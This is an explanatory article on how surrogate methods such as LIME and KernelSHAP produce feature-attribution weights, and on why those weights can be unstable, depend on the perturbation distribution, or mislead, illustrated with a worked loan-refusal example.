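# Surrogate coefficients as explanations of model behaviour: reliability, faithfulness and the reporting of uncertainty

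## How a surrogate model produces attribution weights

Surrogate explanation is a family of methods for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model that is too complicated, or too restricted, to inspect directly. An analyst runs this *explained model* on many altered copies of one input, called *perturbations*, and fits a much simpler *surrogate model* to the outputs. The surrogate is usually linear, so it gives each feature of the input one coefficient, or *weight*, which the analyst presents as that feature's importance. The set of all the weights is an *attribution*. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) in *Which LIME should I trust?*. *When Explanations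 Cannot Be Read* (2026) still describes LIME as popular, even though repeated runs can give different results.

Knab and colleagues list loan approvals among the decisions for which people demand explanations. Suppose a bank's model puts the probability of refusal at 0.90 for a loan application, and the bank turns it down. The applicant asks why and receives a printout with three lines: debt-to-income ratio 0.31, missed payments 0.24, years in current job −0.07. Positive numbers count towards refusal, and none of the numbers has an error bar.

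The applicant would naturally conclude that debt mattered most, missed payments somewhat less, and that a steady job helped a little. The printout does not show whether 0.31 is really larger than 0.24, or whether a second run of the same software would swap the two. Three numbers in a column also suggest that the bank's model adds up separate contributions, but the printout does not show whether it does. These doubts arise from how the numbers are produced.

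### LIME

LIME starts from features that a person can understand, which may differ from the features the explained model uses. A text classifier may work on long numerical vectors, but LIME describes the text by which words are present. For images it uses superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. For a table of loan data the features are the columns. According to its documentation, the LIME software package cuts each numerical column into quartiles by default, so "debt-to-income ratio" means "a debt-to-income ratio in the same quarter of the data as this applicant's". Every feature is then either on (1) or off (0), and the original input has all of them on. This choice of features limits what the explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs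 as retro.

LIME then generates perturbations by drawing random patterns of ones and zeros and turning each pattern into an input that the model can process, such as a sentence with some words missing, a picture with some patches greyed out, or an applicant's record with some values replaced by random ones. The original algorithm also chooses the number of features to keep at random, so some perturbations stay close to the original input and others lose nearly all of its features. By default, the software generates 5,000 perturbations for tabular data and 1,000 for an image.

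LIME then queries the explained model on every perturbation and records one number each time. For a classifier, this number is the probability of one class, so each class of interest needs a separate explanation. LIME needs only these outputs from the explained model, so it works on any model. The queries take most of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 perturbations, but around ten minutes to explain each prediction of Google's Inception image network.

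Since the aim is to describe the model near one particular input, perturbations that resemble that input should count for more. LIME therefore gives each perturbation a closeness score:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is the perturbation, $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the score falls as the distance grows. An identical copy scores 1. The rules for drawing and scoring perturbations together make up the *perturbation distribution*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the meaning of any attribution depends on this choice, among others.

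Finally LIME fits the linear surrogate by weighted least squares. With an intercept written out, it looks for the numbers $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\Big[f(z_i)-\Big(w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j z'_{ij}\Big)\Big]^2 \quad\text{with at most } K \text{ of } w_1,\dots,w_d \text{ different from zero.}$$

Here $N$ is the number of perturbations and $d$ the number of features. $f(z_i)$ is the explained model's output on the $i$-th perturbation, and $z'_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is on in that perturbation and 0 if it is off. The round brackets hold the surrogate's prediction, which is an intercept $w_0$ plus the weight $w_j$ of every feature that is on. The square brackets hold the gap between the model's output and that prediction. LIME squares each gap, multiplies it by the closeness score, and picks the weights that minimise the total.

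The limit $K$ keeps the explanation short enough to read. Searching every subset of $K$ features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select $K$ features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit those $K$ by least squares. The software package keeps at most ten features of a table by default and, instead of least squares, uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero.

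Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* works through the whole procedure on one YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a spam filter flags. Molnar lists five perturbations of the comment and scores their closeness to it more simply, as one minus the share of words removed, so a version missing one of the seven words scores 0.86. The spam probability is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is missing. The surrogate correctly singles out "channel!", giving it a weight of 6.18 and giving zero to the other two words in the printed explanation. That weight can't be a change in probability, which could not exceed 1. The printed table gives no unit, but log-odds (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p) fit, because the step from 0.17 to 0.99 is 6.18 on that scale.

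The LIME documentation lists the software's outputs as the intercept, the features with their weights in order of size, the surrogate's own prediction for the original input, and a measure of fit called R². It lists no standard error or interval. So the bank in the example may simply have printed the weights that the package returned, without hiding anything.

### KernelSHAP

The closeness score in LIME is a matter of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based a principled replacement on Shapley values from game theory. A Shapley value is a player's share of the payout from a joint game. Here the players are the features and the payout is the model's output. A feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

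Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The weights must sum to the model's actual output (together with a base value for the empty input), a feature missing from the input must get zero, and a feature's weight must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual scores do not deliver this. But the same least-squares fit does, if one drops the limit on the number of features and replaces the closeness score with

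$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $|z'|$ is how many of them are on, and $\binom{M}{|z'|}$ is the number of ways to choose that many. This version of the method is KernelSHAP. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Should I Trust You?*, write both methods with a single objective and treat this score as the main difference between them.

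The score hardly measures closeness any more. With ten features, a perturbation that keeps either nine of them or only one scores 0.1, while one that keeps five scores about 0.0014. Perturbations that keep very few features or nearly all of them score highest because they show most directly what a feature does on its own, or what its absence does to an otherwise intact input. When a perturbation keeps all the features or none, the formula divides by zero and the score is infinite, so in practice the surrogate must match the explained model exactly at those two points.

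Computing exact Shapley values requires every combination of features switched on and off, which is over a billion combinations for 30 features. For inputs of that size, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the combinations, so its weights are estimates of the Shapley values. LIME's weights are similarly estimates of those that an unlimited number of perturbations would give.

### Language models

The method also applies to language models once the analyst has chosen the features and the number to record. The features can be the sentences or words of a prompt. The number is often the probability that the model assigns to its original response when parts of the prompt are missing. For example, in *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) fit a sparse linear surrogate to this probability with 98 sentences as features and only 32 perturbations.

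Large language models raise new difficulties. A closed model may return text without probabilities. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) therefore has a smaller open model score the closed model's finished text, so the weights, strictly speaking, describe the smaller model. Deleting single words can leave text that no one would write, and *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports better explanations from fluent rewrites than from broken sentences. Queries to a large model also cost money. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, consider perturbation methods prohibitively expensive for generated text, and train a separate network that picks out influential prompt sentences without further queries.

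### Two kinds of error

If the bank's model looks at only two features, debt and missed payments, and refuses people only when both are bad, there are just four possible perturbations, and the analyst can query them all. With equal closeness scores, least squares gives an intercept of −0.25 and a weight of 0.5 to each feature.

| Debt | Missed payments | Explained model: probability of refusal | Surrogate's prediction |
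|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| on | off | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| off | on | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| off | off | 0.1 | −0.1 |

No linear formula fits these four points better than the surrogate, which is still off by 0.2 on each of them and predicts a negative probability for the last. This gap between the best linear surrogate and the explained model is called *approximation error*. It arises because the model is not linear, so further queries cannot reduce it.

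R² measures how well the surrogate fits the model. It is 1 minus the ratio of two sums, both weighted by the closeness scores. The first is the sum of squared gaps between the model's outputs and the surrogate's, and the second is the sum of squared gaps between the model's outputs and their average. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output, and a value of 0 means that it does no better than a constant. In the table, the two sums are 0.16 and 0.48, so R² is 0.67. Analysts often report R² as the measure of *local fidelity*, which is how well the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs near the input.

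In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tested two open language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, on the sum "3+2=". They preceded the sum with every possible combination of at most one of seven instructions and any of ten solved examples, half of which were wrong, and ran both models on all 8,192 resulting prompts. Regressions on the individual components explained 72% of the variation in performance for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Because the prompts covered every combination, the remaining quarter or so must come from interactions between components.

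The other kind, *sampling error*, is the gap between an estimated weight and its *limit value*, the value it would approach with unlimited perturbations from the same distribution. In the two-feature case, both limit values are 0.4. They depend on the distribution, and both would be 0.53 if the closeness score halved with each feature switched off. If a run misses the third row of the table, the surrogate gives debt a weight of 0 and missed payments a weight of 0.8. If it misses the second row instead, the weights are reversed. In both cases the surrogate fits the remaining three points perfectly, with an R² of 1. Two applicants with identical files could therefore be told different things, one that only the missed payments mattered and the other that only the debt did.

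This would never happen with two features and thousands of perturbations. But twenty features allow more than a million patterns, and 5,000 perturbations cover less than half a percent of them. More perturbations reduce this kind of error. Slack and colleagues show that as their number grows without limit, the uncertainty about the weights shrinks to zero, while the surrogate's misfit settles at the bias its linear form imposes.

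The applicant with the three-line printout can therefore ask the bank what 0.31 measures (in what unit, and compared with which altered applications), how precisely the bank knows it, and whether it describes what the model does. A precisely known weight can still misdescribe the model. In the two-feature case with all four perturbations, there is no sampling error. Judging by the weights, fixing either problem would lower the probability of refusal by 0.4, but it would actually lower it by 0.8.

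## What a coefficient measures

If the bank could query its model infinitely many times, every weight on the printout would equal its limit value, and a second run would print the same three numbers. The applicant would still need to know how the bank drew its perturbations, because the limit values depend on the perturbation distribution as well as on the model.

Multiplying each squared gap by a closeness score has the same effect, in the limit, as drawing perturbations in proportion to their scores. As the number of perturbations grows, the intercept and weights therefore converge to the values that minimise the average squared gap over this score-adjusted distribution. These values define the best linear approximation to the model under that distribution, and each weight is the approximation's slope for one feature.

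The slope takes a simple form when the features switch on and off independently of each other. Least squares then gives each feature the covariance of its on/off value with the output, divided by the variance of that value. If a feature is on with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the mean output with the feature on and with it off. The common factor cancels, which leaves, with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for an average,

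$$w_j=\mathbb{E}[f\mid z'_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid z'_j=0]$$

### AND and XOR

Two small functions show how much a coefficient depends on $p$, the probability that a perturbation keeps each feature. Both functions have two features, and both features are on in the input being explained.

The AND function outputs 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. When the first feature is on, the output is 1 whenever the second is also on, so the mean output is $p$; when the first is off, the output is always 0. The first feature's weight is therefore $p$, and by symmetry so is the second's. The bank's two-feature model from the previous section is 0.1 plus 0.8 times AND, so each weight is $0.8p$, which is 0.4 at $p=0.5$.

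The XOR function ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. For example, a fraud filter might raise an alarm when a file contains one of two linked forms without the other. If the first form is present, the alarm sounds when the second is missing, which happens with probability $1-p$. If the first form is missing, the alarm sounds when the second is present, which happens with probability $p$. The weight on each form is the difference between these probabilities, $1-2p$.

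R² is the variance of the surrogate's predictions divided by the variance of the output. Since the features are independent, the variance of the predictions is $2w^2p(1-p)$, where $w$ is the weight on each feature. R² is therefore $2p/(1+p)$ for AND and $(1-2p)^2/(1-2p(1-p))$ for XOR.

| Probability of keeping a feature | AND: each weight | AND: R² | XOR: each weight | XOR: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
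| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | +0.8 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.8 | 0.78 |

All of these numbers are exact up to rounding. An analyst who keeps few features concludes that each form strongly promotes an alarm, while one who keeps most of them concludes that each form strongly prevents it. Their surrogates fit equally well, and neither analyst has made a mistake. At $p=0.1$ most perturbations contain no forms, and adding one to an empty file sets off the alarm. At $p=0.9$ most perturbations contain both forms, and removing either one sets off the alarm. At $p=0.5$ these effects cancel, so the weights are zero although the output depends on both forms, and using more perturbations would only estimate that zero more precisely.

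Shapley values have the same problem. If both forms are missing in the baseline, they can be added in two orders. The first form added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it from 1 to 0. Each form is first in one order and second in the other, so its average contribution is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For AND, the same calculation gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. In both cases, the Shapley value equals the surrogate weight averaged over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, rather than the weight at one chosen value.

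### Slopes of a model that is not linear

Statisticians met the same problem in ordinary regression, where the data come from the world and the analyst does not choose their distribution. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) drops the assumption that the true relationship is linear and defines the slopes as those of the best linear approximation, which exists for nearly any relationship. It shows that these slopes depend on the distribution of the explanatory variables if and only if the true relationship is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore run the same regression on the same variables and correctly find different slopes, because they sampled different parts of a curve. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the theory to other kinds of regression and defines a model as misspecified when its parameters depend on the distribution of the explanatory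 variables.

If the explained model adds up separate contributions from the on/off features, and no feature duplicates the others, the surrogate's coefficients have the same limit values whichever perturbation distribution the analyst chooses. If the model doesn't combine the features this way, no distribution gives a single correct weight for a feature.

Buja and colleagues also point out that a curve looks straighter over a narrow range. This is the usual argument for explaining a model locally. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) tested how the size of the local region affects the explanation. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, picked one point to explain, and drew perturbations evenly from circles of different sizes around it. Accuracy generally rose as the circle shrank, but the weight of the first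 feature was positive in the largest circle they showed and negative in the smaller ones. To check that this was not due to chance in the sampling, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, and one of the average weights still changed sign between radii.

Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that even a surrogate that is accurate within a very small circle may be of little use, because it covers so few cases. They propose looking at a range of radii instead of searching for the correct one. That seems to me a sensible description of the problem, but it also means that a single column of weights leaves out information the reader needs.

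### Kernel width and bins in LIME

In LIME, the analyst sets the neighbourhood through the kernel width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the effect of this choice in the default implementation for tabular data with continuous features. It proves that the surrogate's coefficients converge to limits given by an explicit formula as the number of perturbations grows. The proof assumes that the model's output is bounded, and it leaves out feature selection and the small ridge penalty. In the paper's experiments with 5,000 perturbations and ordinary kernel widths, the penalty made virtually no difference.

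Their formula rearranges to the difference derived above: the mean output with the feature on minus the mean output with it off, both adjusted for closeness. The bins and the kernel together set the probability that a feature is on. If the software cuts each column into $B$ bins and the kernel width is $\nu$, that probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(B-1)\,e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

With the default four bins, a very wide kernel gives $p=1/4$, because a random draw lands in the applicant's quarter of the data one time in four. As the kernel narrows, $p$ rises towards 1. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, which makes $p$ just over $1/4$ for ten columns. A typical perturbation therefore falls in the same quarter as the applicant on only two or three of the ten columns, so the default explanation is not very local.

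A coefficient can mislead when the model is an XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two columns lies in the applicant's quarter. Both of the applicant's values lie there, so the output is 0, and moving either one alone out of the quarter would raise it to 1. Yet under the default settings with ten columns, the formula gives each of the two columns a weight of nearly +0.5, as if being in this quarter raised the output. The weight falls to zero at a kernel width of about 0.67 and is negative below that. Garreau and von Luxburg also saw this kind of sign change on real data when they varied the kernel width for a model trained on a wine dataset.

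A narrower kernel can help, but it leaves few perturbations with much influence, so it takes many more queries to reach the limit value. *GLIME* (2023) derives a sufficient number of queries that grows exponentially as the kernel narrows. At very small widths, the ridge penalty also starts to pull the coefficients noticeably towards zero.

LIME's bins can also give the same feature coefficients of opposite sign for different applicants, even when the model is linear in the original columns. Suppose the probability of refusal depends only on debt and averages 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 across the four quarters, from least indebted to most. LIME compares the applicant's quarter with the average of the other three. The coefficient for debt is therefore 0.6 − 0.47 = +0.13 for an applicant in the third quarter and 0.4 − 0.53 = −0.13 for one in the second, although more debt raises the risk of refusal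 for both. The kernel width does not affect these values because LIME treats the other three quarters as equally distant.

With an odd number of bins, the average for the middle bin can match the average for the others, which brings the feature's weight close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this on a linear model with ten features, for an input near the centre of evenly spread data. All ten weights were clearly nonzero with four bins but close to zero with five. They also show that the coefficients for two inputs in the same bins have the same limit values, even if the model's outputs for those inputs differ.

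Some of their results are favourable to LIME. A feature that the model ignores gets a limit value of zero, and the weights for the sum of two models are the sums of the weights for each. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives similar formulas for text and finds the explanations meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

The sizes of LIME's weights can misrepresent how much each feature matters. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a simplified version of LIME that measures closeness in the original columns. They applied it to the function $10x_1-10x_2$, in which both features matter equally, and got weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the second weight vanish. In the default software, kernel width doesn't change the weights' limit values for a linear model, but the bins can erase a feature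 just as completely, as the five-bin experiment shows.

### What stands in for an absent feature

A model usually can't accept a missing value, so switching a feature off means replacing it with something else. Sarpong and Commey list common choices for this replacement, called the reference or *baseline*: zero, the average of the data, random records from the training set, or something suited to the kind of input, such as a blurred copy of a photograph.

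Garreau and von Luxburg note that, for a linear model, KernelSHAP gives a feature its coefficient in the model times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. Suppose each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio adds 0.01 to the probability of refusal, and the applicant's ratio is 45%. With the same model, the bank could report that debt contributes +0.45 compared with an imaginary person with no debt, +0.15 compared with an average applicant at 30%, or −0.05 compared with the average refused applicant at 50%.

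The baseline also affects the Shapley values for XOR. Compared with an empty file, both forms had values of 0. Compared with a file that contains only the first form, the first gets 0 and the second gets −1, because adding the second form is now the only change and it turns the alarm off.

It also matters whether the replacement values preserve the links between features. People with heavy debts tend to miss payments, but tabular LIME draws each column separately, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, so it can generate a heavily indebted applicant with no missed payments. The bank's explanation would then depend partly on how the model treats kinds of applicant that rarely occur. Another approach is to draw the absent features from records that resemble the applicant in the features still present. Sarpong and Commey observe that the two approaches agree in general only when the features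 are independent. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes, citing earlier work, that drawing from similar records can give a large attribution to a feature the model never uses. This happens because knowing an unused feature changes the expected output if it reveals the value of a used one.

### Units

When the surrogate uses original measurements instead of on/off features, the size of a weight depends on the units of the column. In a regression of homelessness across 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues report a slope of −0.183 for median income in thousands of dollars and 4.629 for the percentage of vacant property, which makes income look negligible beside vacancy. The income slope would be −0.000183 if income were measured in dollars, and −18.3, the largest in the table by absolute value, if it were measured in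 hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fitted predictions are identical in all three cases, so a ranking of the slopes by size reflects the choice of units more than how each variable relates to homelessness.

On/off features remove this problem because each weight refers to switching one feature on. The output scale still matters, and changing it can do more than rescale the weights. A logistic regression on on/off features adds up contributions to the log-odds, so weights for the log-odds are the same under every perturbation distribution. Weights for the probability do depend on the distribution, because the probability is not a sum of separate contributions. If a printout doesn't name the output scale, the reader can't tell whether the weights depend on the perturbation distribution.

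### Completeness and linearity do not settle local questions

Bilodeau and colleagues examine attributions with two properties that give them a stronger mathematical basis than LIME. An attribution is *complete* if its numbers add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it alone. Exact Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, have both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

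The question they ask is the applicant's question. Near this input, does the output rise or fall when one feature increases, or does it not react at all? They treat the answer as a test between two hypotheses, based on the attribution alone. A test's *specificity* is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that one is true, and its *sensitivity* is the probability that it rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that the user considers possible. Their theorem states that for every complete and linear method,

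$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The case of a single feature shows why. Completeness then makes the attribution equal to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose the applicant's probability of refusal is 0.5 and rises with debt around the applicant's level of debt. Debt gets an attribution of +0.3 if the baseline average is 0.2, zero if it is 0.5, and −0.3 if it is 0.8. A flexible model can behave the same way around the applicant in all three cases and differ only for people with very different debts. The probability could also fall with debt around the applicant and still produce any of the three attributions. Linearity extends the argument to several features, because when a model uses only debt, debt must get the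 same attribution as it would if it were the only feature.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, which excludes two-valued features like those in the XOR example (according to the paper, features with more than a few distinct values could be covered in the same way). Second, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Third, and most importantly, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave the same way near the input but bend farther away from it. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units, which build functions out of straight pieces, meet this condition, but linear models don't, and these attributions work for them.

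Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a simple family of one-variable polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the local slope between a quarter and half of the time. This is the theoretical part of their reply to the objection that a guarantee against the worst case may be too much to ask, since training might never produce the awkward models constructed in the proof.

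They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tested whether attributions could predict either the direction of the change or whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and a version of LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The networks were small, so the exact results may not carry over to other systems, but they suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

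Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's surrogate need not reproduce the model's output at the input. LIME is therefore not complete, and the theorem does not apply to it, but this exemption guarantees nothing about LIME.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing whether a small change in a feature affects the output by making the change and querying the model. Their formula gives the number of queries needed if the output can't change faster than the feature does (on a common scale). For one feature, five random queries within a 5% change detect an effect of at least 0.01 about 92% of the time, without false alarms. For ten features changing together, they estimate that detecting an effect over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct queries therefore suit a specific question about one feature, but the number needed to search through combinations of features grows quickly.

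### Inferences that a weight does not support

A weight describes the model, not the world. Garreau and von Luxburg retell a well-known case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, probably because these patients received faster treatment. An explanation that gave asthma a negative weight would describe the model correctly, and a doctor could use it to catch the flaw, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be dangerously wrong. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

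The applicant also can't tell from the weights what a large change would achieve. In the two-feature bank model, repairing either problem has twice the effect its weight suggests, but repairing both achieves no more than repairing one. With LIME's bins, "off" covers all of the other three quarters of the data, so the weight for debt mixes the effect of owing less with the effect of owing more, and the applicant is interested in only one of those.

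A feature with a near-zero weight can still affect the output, because its effects in different combinations of features can cancel. In the XOR filter, both forms have Shapley values of exactly zero, yet removing either one sets off the alarm. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu and co-authors concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That conclusion may be correct, but it needs evidence that the rules' effects in different combinations did not cancel, which Shapley values can't provide.

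Comparing weights between applicants is risky for a similar reason. The applicants in the second and third quarters of debt had weights of −0.13 and +0.13 under the same model, because LIME compared each with a different set of alternatives. An auditor with these printouts might think that the bank rewards debt in some customers and punishes it in others. A fair comparison would need at least a common baseline and a common definition of "off". Even then, a nonlinear model can respond differently at different points.

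### Weights as average effects

Coefficients can be over-interpreted, but they can still be meaningful when a linear model is wrong. The statistician David Freedman asked why applied researchers should care about the precision of an estimate of the wrong parameter. Buja and colleagues answer that the parameter isn't wrong and only needs a useful interpretation. They show that a regression slope, after adjusting for the other variables, is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of observations, with more weight on pairs that lie further apart. This holds whether or not the relationship is linear.

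For independent on/off features, the weight is the average change in the output when one switches the feature on and leaves the others as the perturbation drew them. In the XOR case, adding a form raises the output by 1 when the other form is absent and lowers it by 1 when the other is present. These situations are equally common, so the average is zero. That is the form's true average effect over these files, and it misleads only when someone reads it as a measure of whether the form matters.

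An average is most informative when the individual effects are similar. Buja and colleagues give the example of $y=x^2$. If $x$ is spread evenly around zero, the slope is zero and $y$ has no overall direction. If $x$ is always positive, the slope is positive and correctly shows that $y$ rises throughout. If $x$ also varies little compared with its average, a straight line fits very well. A slope can therefore summarise the same function well under one distribution of $x$ and poorly under another, and the analyst can tell which by stating the distribution and measuring the fit.

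R² alone can't show whether a surrogate is accurate at the input being explained, because it averages the fit over the whole distribution of perturbations. At $p=0.1$ the XOR surrogate has an R² of 0.78, which many readers would find respectable. But for the input itself, where both forms are present, the surrogate predicts 1.62 and the model's output is 0. Only one perturbation in a hundred has both forms present, so this error hardly affects R². LIME reports the surrogate's prediction for the input, and comparing it with the model's output would reveal the error.

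At $p=0.9$ the R² is again 0.78, but the surrogate predicts 0.02 for the input and 0.82 after one form is removed, against true values of 0 and 1. Here the weight of −0.8 describes the effect of removing a single form fairly well. It is still misleading about removing both, since the surrogate then predicts 1.62 but the alarm does not go off.

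## Why the weights change

A limit value is defined for one trained model, one perturbation distribution and an unlimited number of queries. In practice, the analyst can run only a limited number of queries, the bank retrains its model from time to time, and a model on another company's servers may return different outputs for the same query. Each of these can change the reported weights while the applicant's file stays the same, and a remedy for one often does not address the others.

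### The random draw of perturbations

Suppose the features switch on and off independently, each is on half the time, and all closeness scores are equal. In a run of $N$ perturbations, debt is then on in about $N/2$. Its weight is the mean output with debt on minus the mean output with debt off, after adjusting for the other features. The part of the output that the surrogate can't account for has standard deviation $\sigma$.

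A mean of $N/2$ values with this spread has a variance of $2\sigma^2/N$. The two means come from different perturbations, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, $4\sigma^2/N$. Its square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a run's weight and the limit value:

$$\mathrm{SE}(w_j)\approx\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

In the two-feature bank model, the surrogate was off by exactly 0.2 on each of the four combinations, so $\sigma$ is 0.2. Each weight then has a standard error of 0.04 with 100 perturbations and about 0.006 with 5,000, while the weight itself approaches 0.4 as the number of perturbations grows. Halving the standard error takes four times as many perturbations.

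The bank's model is deterministic, but the surrogate's weights still have a standard error because the surrogate fits the model poorly. If the model simply added up contributions from the on/off features, $\sigma$ would be zero, and least squares would return the same weights in every run with enough different perturbations to solve for them. When the surrogate fits badly, the weights depend on which of the badly fitted points a run draws. The larger the approximation error, the more perturbations the analyst needs to keep sampling error small.

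The applicant asked whether a second run might swap the first two lines of the printout, and the formula can also be used to answer this. Suppose the limit values are 0.31 and 0.24, $\sigma$ is again 0.2, and the errors in the two weights are independent. The standard error of the difference between the weights is then $\sqrt2$ times that of a single weight, and the normal distribution gives the chance that a run puts missed payments first.

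| Perturbations | Standard error of one weight | Standard error of the gap | Chance of the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.008 | practically zero |

LIME's actual settings usually make the error larger than this. If a feature is on with probability $p$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, which is smallest at $p=0.5$ and two-thirds larger at $p=0.9$. Uneven closeness scores also reduce the number of perturbations that count. If 500 out of 5,000 score 1 and the rest score almost nothing, only about 500 count, and the standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.018. For tables, $\sigma$ also includes variation caused by the original values differing within each of LIME's bins.

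*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli et al., 2020) uses a more general formula from regression theory. Ignoring the ridge penalty, the variances of the weights are the diagonal entries of $\sigma^2(X^\top WX)^{-1}$, where $X$ holds the perturbations and $W$ their closeness scores. With equal scores and features that are on half the time, this again gives $2\sigma/\sqrt N$. With uneven scores, the formula can understate the error because it assumes that outputs with low scores are noisier, whereas in LIME a low score only means that the perturbation is far from the original input. Methods such as BayesLIME report this kind of uncertainty as an interval around each weight.

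None of these formulas works when there are fewer perturbations than features, as in the ContextCite example, because ordinary least squares then has no unique solution. ContextCite's weights therefore also depend on the assumption that most sentences contribute nothing. Because LIME keeps only some features, a feature near the cut-off can have a modest weight in one run and be missing from the next, even though its underlying estimate has barely changed.

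Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, gave an early demonstration that LIME can select different features when it is run repeatedly on the same point. They generated data with eight features, divided it into six regions with a decision tree, and labelled the points in each region by a linear rule in which three features had a coefficient of 1. They then trained a random forest on this data, picked one point in each region and ran LIME on it 100 times, keeping three features each time. In about half of the regions, LIME also mostly chose the features that divide the data into regions across runs, and neglected the three in the local rule.

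This second problem comes from the perturbation distribution, so more perturbations would not have corrected it. When Zhang and colleagues cut the spread of the perturbations around one point to a tenth, LIME picked up the three local features and dropped a dividing feature it had previously favoured. With a gradient-boosted model instead of the forest, the same change also recovered the local features but did not fully remove the dividing one. The known coefficients describe the data, and the forest may have learnt something slightly different, so the experiment can't show exactly how far LIME's explanations were from the model.

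Zhang and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty: the random draw for a single input, the choice of settings such as the number and spread of the perturbations, and differences between inputs in how credible the explanations make the model look. They illustrate the third with a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% test accuracy. For one post, 100 runs kept returning "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which suit the topic. For another, the selected words were uninformative. This third kind of uncertainty can arise even when nothing changes between runs, and it matters to anyone who judges a whole model by one or two explanations.

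They also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk of reoffending. For two high-risk records, LIME selected nearly the same features in every run. Two records are very few, but the contrast with the synthetic data suggests that analysts have to measure instability for each model they explain.

### The order of the features

Readers tend to care more about the order of the features than about their exact weights. The reliability of that order depends on the gaps between the weights as well as on their standard errors, so the same software with the same settings can rank features reliably for one applicant and arbitrarily for the next. Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a gradient-boosted credit model with 100 variables and got mostly small weights of nearly equal size. When weights are this close, even a small sampling error is enough to change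 their order.

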